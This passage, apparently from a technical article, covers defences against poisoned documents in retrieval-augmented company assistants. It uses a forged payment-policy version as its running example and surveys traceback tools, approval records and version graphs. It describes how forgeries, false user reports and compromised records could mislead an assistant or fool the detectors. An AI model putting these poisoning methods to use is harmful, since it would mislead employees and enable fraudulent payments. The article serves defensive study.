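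*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) moves part of the decision out of the model and into ordinary code, which ranks inputs by the standing of their source and chooses any outside action from trusted inputs alone. In tests with Gemma 4 26B, the share of cases in which the system resisted untrusted text rose from 27% to 94%, while quality on clean inputs fell by about 4%. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, the system resisted in 87% of cases. It also named the source of a less trusted fact in 92% of cases, up from 0%. For FIN-12, it would give an answer such as "two signatures; an unverified document gives a higher limit". However, Shkolnikov focused mainly on injected instructions, and the 94% may not carry over to false statements.

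### Tracing a wrong answer to a document

Records made at ingestion are also useful after an attack. Suppose the employee sends the $6,000 on one signature and somebody reports the assistant's answer as wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics to find the document responsible. It retrieves the top k passages for the question and uses a language model to judge whether each would lead to the reported answer. It sets aside those that would and retrieves more until it has k that would not.

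In tests with three attacks on three question sets, RAGForensics classified 97.4–99.6% of texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine texts and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. It also remained accurate when attackers added the correct answer to the planted text. This matters because a text that claims to replace version 3 will often include the old limit.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught the Lie?* that, on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGForensics missed 54–87% of the texts planted by four attacks. These attacks try to make an assistant refuse to answer instead of giving a false answer. Instructions inside the planted texts misled the model that was judging them.

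The same paper introduces RAGOrigin, which uses scores instead of asking a model for a verdict. It first takes passages in groups of k, in order of similarity to the question, and checks whether each group alone reproduces the wrong answer. It stops once half of the groups don't. If the first five passages reproduce the answer and the next five don't, there are ten candidates. Each candidate u then gets a responsibility score,

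RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

where ES is the passage's similarity to the question, SC is how well a language model can predict the question from the passage, and GC is how well it can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question. The software puts the three on a common scale before averaging them. It then divides the candidates into two clusters and flags the one with the higher scores.

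Across nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of genuine texts and missed at most 1% of planted ones. Removing the flagged texts cut the success rate of every attack to 1% or less. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees.

These results are good, but both tools find the text that caused an answer, whether or not it was planted. If the CFO really did approve version 4, an employee who remembers the old limit might report "one signature" as a mistake. RAGForensics would then flag the genuine policy, because its prompt tells the model to disregard whether the answer is correct. RAGOrigin relies on honest user reports. An attacker with no write access could report the correct answer, "two signatures", as a mistake and get version 3 flagged. Someone therefore has to check the approval record before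 deleting anything. *ToxicRAG* leaves tests of both tools against its false updates for future work.

Neither tool identifies the person behind a document. The company can use the ingestion record to trace the flagged text to the account that uploaded it, then find that account's other uploads. If the assistant also logs which passages it used, the company can find the other employees who received the false limit.

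### Stolen accounts, old files and urgent notices

One reader in aminerj's thread proposed treating a document as authoritative only if it links to a person in the organisation. Another replied that a document planted from a stolen account has a valid owner. This objection is correct for records of who submitted a document.

A fake approval is less effective when the real approvals are kept in a separate record that the document's author cannot write. Suppose 300 people can upload to the knowledge base and three can approve payment policies. If the system checks the approval record, an attacker needs one of those three accounts instead of any of the 300. If a policy needs approval from two people, one stolen account isn't enough. These checks don't stop a dishonest CFO, but a CFO with full power over payment limits could change the policy anyway.

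Old documents are a bigger practical problem, because version 3 may date from before the company kept approval records. A strict check would then exclude the trusted policy along with the forgery. Hashing every file on the day the check starts would protect against later changes, but it would also register any forgery already in the store. A company could begin by having owners confirm the few documents that can cause expensive mistakes, and leave less important ones for later.

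Strict checks can also delay a notice that people need at once. If the finance department discovers a fraud on Friday evening and suspends all payments above $500, waiting until Monday for an approval record could be costly. One compromise is to show an unverified notice immediately, with a label and an expiry time, if it makes a rule stricter, and to hold it back until somebody confirms it if it makes a rule looser. The model won't make this distinction by itself. He tested planted values that loosened building rules and others that tightened them, and found no difference in how often the attacks succeeded. Under this compromise, an attacker could still plant a false suspension and stop payments for a weekend, but the company would keep its money.

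## Version ordering kept outside the documents

An approval record can show that the CFO approved the text of version 4, but not what version 4 replaces, which offices it covers, or which policy applied last October. For that, a company needs a version record, a maintained list of which document replaces which and from what date. Like the approval record, it has to be in a store that uploaders can't write to.

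### Replacements as a graph

A version record can take the form of a graph. Each point is one issued text, identified by its number, version and hash. Each link is a decision to replace one text with another, and has five parts:

(A, B, S, d, w)

Document B replaces document A on the matters in S, from date d, by decision of w. If B replaces A entirely, S covers everything in A. For the one-page amendment to FIN-12, S contains only the payment limit.

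If the CFO reinstates version 3 in September, somebody adds a new point with version 3's text and links version 4 to it, so following the links never leads back to an earlier point.

For a question about date t, the assistant should accept that B replaces A only if three conditions hold:

1. The record contains the link.
2. On date d, w had the power to change A on the matters in S.
3. The link has taken effect, so d ≤ t.

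The first condition excludes the planted version 4, whatever its text claims. The second covers the case where an honest clerk enters the sales director's memo as a replacement for FIN-12. The third prevents a new policy from applying early.

*Controlling Authority Retrieval* uses a looser definition, in which a later document replaces an earlier one if it concerns the same subject and has the right type, such as a patch release that follows a vulnerability report. The definition doesn't depend on who issued the later document, so a forger could probably satisfy it.

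### Finding the version in force

With the record in place, software can choose the policy before the model sees any text:

1. Identify the matter, the office and the date that the question concerns, using today's date if the question has none.
2. Search the documents as usual, and use the record to find the policy family that the results belong to. Set aside results that aren't in the record.
3. Start from the family's first version and follow every accepted link that covers the matter and the office, until no link leads further.
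4. If this leads to exactly one text, fetch it from the system of record and give it to the model. Otherwise, ask the policy's owner.

The search only has to find one version of the right policy, so a genuine notice with unusual wording can rank far down the results and still reach the model through its link. For questions about the past, it matters that the model starts from the first version, because the search may return a version that didn't exist at the time in question.

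*Controlling Authority Retrieval* describes a similar procedure with two operations. The first adds to the search results every document that replaces one of them. The second keeps what the paper calls the active frontier,

front(X) = {x ∈ X : nothing in X replaces x}

To answer questions about a past date, both operations have to ignore links that took effect later.

The table shows the lookup on three questions. Version 3 took effect on 1 February 2025, and the genuine version 4 on 1 July 2026.

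| Question | Link from version 3 | Text retrieved | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6,000 invoice in August 2026, version 4 planted | None | Version 3 | Two |
| $6,000 invoice in August 2026, version 4 genuine | To version 4 | Version 4 | One |
| $6,000 payment in October 2025, version 4 genuine | To version 4, not yet in effect | Version 3 | Two |

The lookup gets the first two rows right because it doesn't use anything that version 4 claims about itself.

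The third row works only if the company keeps its old versions. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) tested this with 209 questions about French tax law on past dates. A system that searched only the current text scored close to zero, which was almost guaranteed because that text lacked the right value for 208 of the questions. A system that had to find both the article and the version for the date scored 98.3%, nearly as much as the 99.1% the model scored when given the right version directly.

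### The internet standards series

The internet's technical standards provide a working precedent. An office called the RFC Editor publishes them in a series of numbered documents called RFCs (Requests for Comments). Under the *RFC Style Guide* (Flanagan and Ginoza, 2014), an RFC that replaces earlier ones lists their numbers in its header after the word "Obsoletes", and one that amends earlier RFCs lists them after "Updates".

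An RFC's text doesn't change after publication, so the reverse links, from older RFCs to newer ones, have to be kept elsewhere. Daigle and Kolkman's *RFC Streams, Headers, and Boilerplates* (2009), which is RFC 5741, couldn't have included a reference to a successor from 2016. But the RFC Editor's page for it lists "Obsoleted by: RFC 7841", which is the revision by Halpern, Daigle and Kolkman (2016). Amendments are handled the same way. In *Definition of new tags for relations between RFCs*, Kuehlewind and Krishnan (2023) explain that when an amending RFC is published, the older one gains an "Updated by" tag in its metadata.

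In the RFC series, claiming to replace a document is also separate from replacing it. Anyone can submit a draft that claims to replace any RFC. For example, a proposed new edition of the style guide by Ginoza, Mahoney and Russo (2025) has the header "Obsoletes: 7322 (if approved)". The existing guide, RFC 7322, stays in force unless the RFC Editor publishes the new one, which requires approval from a recognised body. A planted FIN-12 version 4 is like a draft that leaves out "if approved". Leaving those words out of an RFC draft would make no difference, because readers can check the index.

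Readers who skip the index can easily miss a replacement. *ID-Nits obsoles/updates vs mention in Abstract*, a message on an RFC mailing list, reports that of 393 RFCs that replaced or amended others, 130 had abstracts that left out at least one of the affected documents. A retrieval system that received only the abstract would also miss that relationship.

The RFC precedent only partly applies to company policies. RFCs are public, many engineers read them closely, and the RFC Editor has maintained the index for decades. A company's policies have far fewer readers, and often nobody has the job of maintaining an index.

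### Later rules and higher rules

A company might hope to avoid this work by deriving the links from general principles. Two well-known legal principles are that a later law prevails over an earlier one and a higher law over a lower one. The UN's International Law Commission also noted, in draft conclusions from 2006, that legal norms differ in both rank and date.

The two principles conflict when the lower rule is the later one. Suppose the board resolved in 2024 that any payment above $5,000 needs two signatures, and the CFO's genuine version 4 then raises the limit to $10,000. The $6,000 invoice would need only one signature under version 4, but two under the resolution. The resolution is the higher rule and should prevail, because the CFO can't change it. The second acceptance condition would reject a link from the resolution to version 4. But the link from version 3 to version 4 would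 pass, since the CFO controls FIN-12, and a lookup within that family would return the $10,000 limit. Somebody therefore has to notice the conflict when version 4 enters the record.

The RFC series has had the same difficulty. In *Question about Obsoleted vs. Historic*, another mailing-list discussion, a participant quoted the index entry for RFC 822, the 1982 standard for email messages. The entry listed RFC 822 as obsoleted by RFC 2822 but gave it the status "Standard", which was higher than its successor's. The participant called the entry accurate and blamed confusion in the standards process, which hadn't settled whether a newly proposed standard supersedes an old full one. Such differences in status are common. Carpenter (2024), in *What obsoletes what?*, counted 1,330 obsoleted RFCs in the index, only 741 of which had a successor with the same status.

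A third principle, that a specific rule prevails over a general one, adds more conflicts. A general limit from 2026 may or may not be meant to override a 2025 special rule for new suppliers. The principles can help someone spot a missing link, but a person with the authority to decide still has to enter it.

### Version-aware retrieval on honest documents

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) is one of several systems that track versions. It uses a graph with levels for categories, documents, versions, contents and changes. During indexing, a language model reads each document's title, type and version number from its first pages. Software then groups the versions of each document, puts them in order, and compares neighbouring versions line by line. At search time, a model classifies each question as being about content, a list of versions or a change. For questions about content,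 the system can restrict the search to a particular version.

Huwiler and colleagues tested this on 100 questions about 34 software documents. With DeepSeek-R1 70B, VersionRAG answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for a plain pipeline and 64% for GraphRAG, which builds a general graph of entities and relationships. On the 20 questions about a specific version, VersionRAG scored 100% and the plain pipeline scored 55%. Its score dropped to 60% on changes that no changelog mentioned, where the other two systems scored at most 10%. With the smaller Llama 3 8B, its overall accuracy fell to 55%, only eight points above the plain pipeline.

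*Controlling Authority Retrieval* tested a two-stage method. It first runs an ordinary search, then takes identifiers from the results, such as the name of a software package, and looks up later documents with the same identifier. The table shows how often each method retrieved the document in force and returned no outdated document without its replacement.

| Documents | Ordinary search | Two stages |
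| --- | --- | --- |
| Software vulnerabilities and patches | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| US Supreme Court rulings and overrulings | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| Drug approvals and recalls | 6.4% | 77.4% |

When a patch existed, GPT-4o-mini wrongly claimed that there was none on 39% of questions with ordinary search and 16% with two stages.

The deployed system in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* comes closest to a version record. It stores replacement links in separate fields and filters out documents that aren't in force before it ranks the rest. Its designers considered writing the status into each passage instead, for example "superseded by X", but rejected this partly because the model might rely on a closer-matching passage despite the note, and partly because a replacement usually arrives after the old document is already in the index. With separate fields, the system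 only has to change one link when that happens.

On 200 questions about Chinese official rules, this system scored 97.7 out of 100 and Google's hosted file search scored 88.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 5.7 to 13.8 points. The two systems also used different models, indexes and answer templates, so the version filter may explain only part of the difference. Fifteen of Google's answers scored zero. Six were empty, two had no citations and seven were wrong. The paper describes three of the wrong answers, and none clearly came from an outdated version.

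### Forged histories

Neither the VersionRAG tests nor the comparison with Google's service included a forged document, so their accuracy figures measure how well the systems handle genuine version histories, not how well they resist forgeries. Resistance depends on where the version links come from.

VersionRAG takes version numbers from the documents. The planted FIN-12 has "version 4" at the top of its first page, so the system would presumably file it as the successor to version 3. If the assistant then searched only the latest version, it would leave the genuine policy out of the prompt. Nothing there would contradict the forgery, so the attack would be more likely to succeed than against a plain pipeline.

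The two-stage method has a similar weakness, because a forger who copies the right identifier gets the document promoted even if it matches the question poorly. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* tests a close case, using stray documents about the same employee and shares as the question. On its hardest type of question, choosing by identifier and timestamp succeeded 65.2% of the time, and adding rules about which types of event can replace which raised this to 77.6%. But the stray documents weren't designed to deceive, and a forger would choose an event type that satisfies the rules.

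The system for Chinese rules also uses a model to extract replacement links from the documents, but people review the results. How well it protects against a forged policy depends on whether the reviewers check each claimed replacement with the issuer or only check that the model copied it correctly.

Inferring links from the resemblance between documents wouldn't help either. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check answers that each cited an RFC. The models received the titles, dates and abstracts of the cited RFC and a newer one, but no statement of how the two were related. When the newer RFC was a replacement, the models identified it as one in 29–33 of 33 cases if the titles were nearly the same, but in only 2–13 of 15 if they differed. They also mistook some amendments for full replacements, always where the titles were nearly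 identical. Shah and colleagues suggest that the models treat resemblance as evidence of replacement. If so, a forged FIN-12 that copies version 3's title and layout would look like its successor even without a supersession claim.

### Missing links

A lookup can return an outdated version if the record is incomplete. If the finance department issues a genuine version 4 and nobody records that it replaces version 3, the assistant keeps quoting version 3. A company that issues 200 replacement notices a year and forgets to record 2% of them would leave four withdrawn policies in use.

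If a company stores "replaces" and "replaced by" separately, somebody can update one and forget the other. To prevent this, software should store each link once and compute the reverse direction from it. Even then, a page may not show every link. According to *Listing updating RFCs in RFCs* (2024), an RFC page left out part of its "Updated by" list until the RFC Editor fixed the display in April 2024.

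Shah and colleagues tested whether a model could fill the remaining gaps by reading the documents. They deleted half of the 48 links from a correct record, then showed each model a line from the damaged record along with the texts. The table gives the number of outdated citations each model caught among the 24 with a deleted link.

| Model | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning about gaps |
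| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Even the true statement that the record contained no replacement lowered the scores. Calling that line an unverified note, or warning that the record had gaps, restored most of the lost catches for three models.

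These fixes also brought back false alarms. Given only the texts, GPT-5.5 wrongly treated 8 of 48 amended RFCs as replaced. Adding the record line, which was correct for these RFCs, cut the errors to zero, but adding the warning brought them back to eight. The models therefore seem to follow either the record or the texts rather than weigh one against the other.

The test covers only 48 links from one collection, and newer models may do better. The results also depend on which links are missing. Claude lost one of its 11 catches in a pilot with other deletions, but eight of 17 in this test. Still, the results favour giving the two jobs to separate parts of the system. The lookup chooses the policy, and a model that hasn't seen the record compares the texts and reports possible missing links to the policy's owner. The planted version 4 would also trigger a report, so the owner would learn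 about it while employees continue to receive version 3.

### Partial amendments and regional exceptions

Partial replacement is harder to record than full replacement. Kuehlewind and Krishnan complain that authors use the "Updates" tag for several purposes, so readers can't tell from the tag what has changed. A link in a company's record should therefore list the matters it covers, as S does.

The matters a version record tracks may be smaller than a clause. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives the example of a construction contract whose concrete clause required Grade 25 in the 2020 base version and was changed by documents from 2022 and 2024. The permanent station box now needs Grade 40, but retaining walls that aren't attached to it may stay at Grade 30. If the record had only one link for the whole clause, a lookup would return a single grade, which would be wrong for one of the structures.

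Amendments can also have successors. A participant in *"Obsoleting" a perfectly valid document* traced this through the RFCs on RIP, a protocol for routing internet traffic. RFC 1388 updated RFC 1058, and RFC 1723 then replaced RFC 1388 and kept the "Updates" link to RFC 1058. RFC 2453 replaced RFC 1723 but dropped that link because the new document stood on its own. A reader who followed only the direct links from RFC 1058 could miss the newest document. The lookup therefore has to continue from an amendment to whatever replaces it.

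A regional exception works like an amendment that covers only some people. Suppose version 3 lets offices set lower limits and the Lisbon office chooses $500. The record needs a link from version 3 to Lisbon's notice, and the link must apply only to the limit and only to Lisbon. The assistant also needs the employee's work location. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* notes that users often leave out such details because they don't know that the answer depends on them. Before declining to answer for lack of evidence, its system relaxes its filters one at a time so that a wrongly tagged document isn't lost. If it does decline, it names the missing information. For payment limits, relaxing the region filter could give an employee another office's limit, so this filter should stay strict.

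### Two current versions and backdated entries

Sometimes the links lead from one document to two successors. According to Carpenter, RFC 1574 and RFC 1575 both obsoleted RFC 1139. Another participant in his discussion saw no problem with this, because the two formed a bundle and could have been a single document. Two successors are acceptable if they cover different matters.

If the CFO and an acting deputy each issue a version 4 with a different limit, the lookup should stop and have a person choose between them. Choosing the later one automatically would bring back the weakness of sorting by date. It would be better still for the software to reject a second link from version 3 on the same matter unless the new text explicitly replaces the other version 4.

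Each link needs an entry date as well as an effective date, so that auditors can detect backdating. Suppose somebody adds a link on 10 August that makes the $10,000 limit effective from 1 February. An employee who sent $6,000 on one signature in March now appears to have followed the rules. The entry might be fraudulent, or it might correct a typing error. If the software records the entry date from its own clock, an auditor can compare the limit that today's record gives for March with the limit the record gave in March. A company could require a second approver whenever the effective date is earlier than the entry date.

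### A new policy with no predecessor

An attacker can avoid the acceptance rule by not claiming to replace anything. The planted document might be called "Supplier payment procedure", have its own document number, and allow payments of up to $10,000 with one signature. It contradicts FIN-12 without mentioning it, so there is no replacement claim to check.

If the assistant uses only registered documents, the lookup excludes this one. But many companies will want the assistant to use unregistered files too, such as meeting notes and manuals, because registering everything takes too much work. A workable compromise is to list the matters that need a registered policy, such as payment limits, and have the assistant answer questions about them only from registered documents. A new policy on a listed matter then needs a link to the existing one or a decision from its owner.

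This makes step 1 of the lookup the weak point, since software has to match a question about "paying a vendor invoice" to the topic of payment limits. If it doesn't, the question goes to ordinary search, where the planted procedure competes with FIN-12 as before. Applying the list to questions is safer than applying it to documents, because the attacker writes the document but usually not the question.

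### A compromised record

Anyone who can write to the version record can reliably change the assistant's answers. If an attacker adds a false link from version 3 to the planted version 4, the lookup retrieves the forgery every time and leaves version 3 out of the prompt. A plain pipeline would at least have given the model both limits. Deleting a link is just as harmful, because the lookup then treats a withdrawn policy as current.

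The record is still easier to protect than the knowledge base because, like the approval record, it needs only a few editors. The company can require two editors for each link on a payment policy, and let staff end a link with a dated entry but never delete it. The software can also notify the old policy's owner of every new link, so that someone is more likely to notice a false one before the next large invoice.

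None of this works if software fills the record automatically from uploaded documents. Anyone who can upload a file could then create a link by typing "replaces version 3" in it, and the record would only contain the claims it was meant to check.
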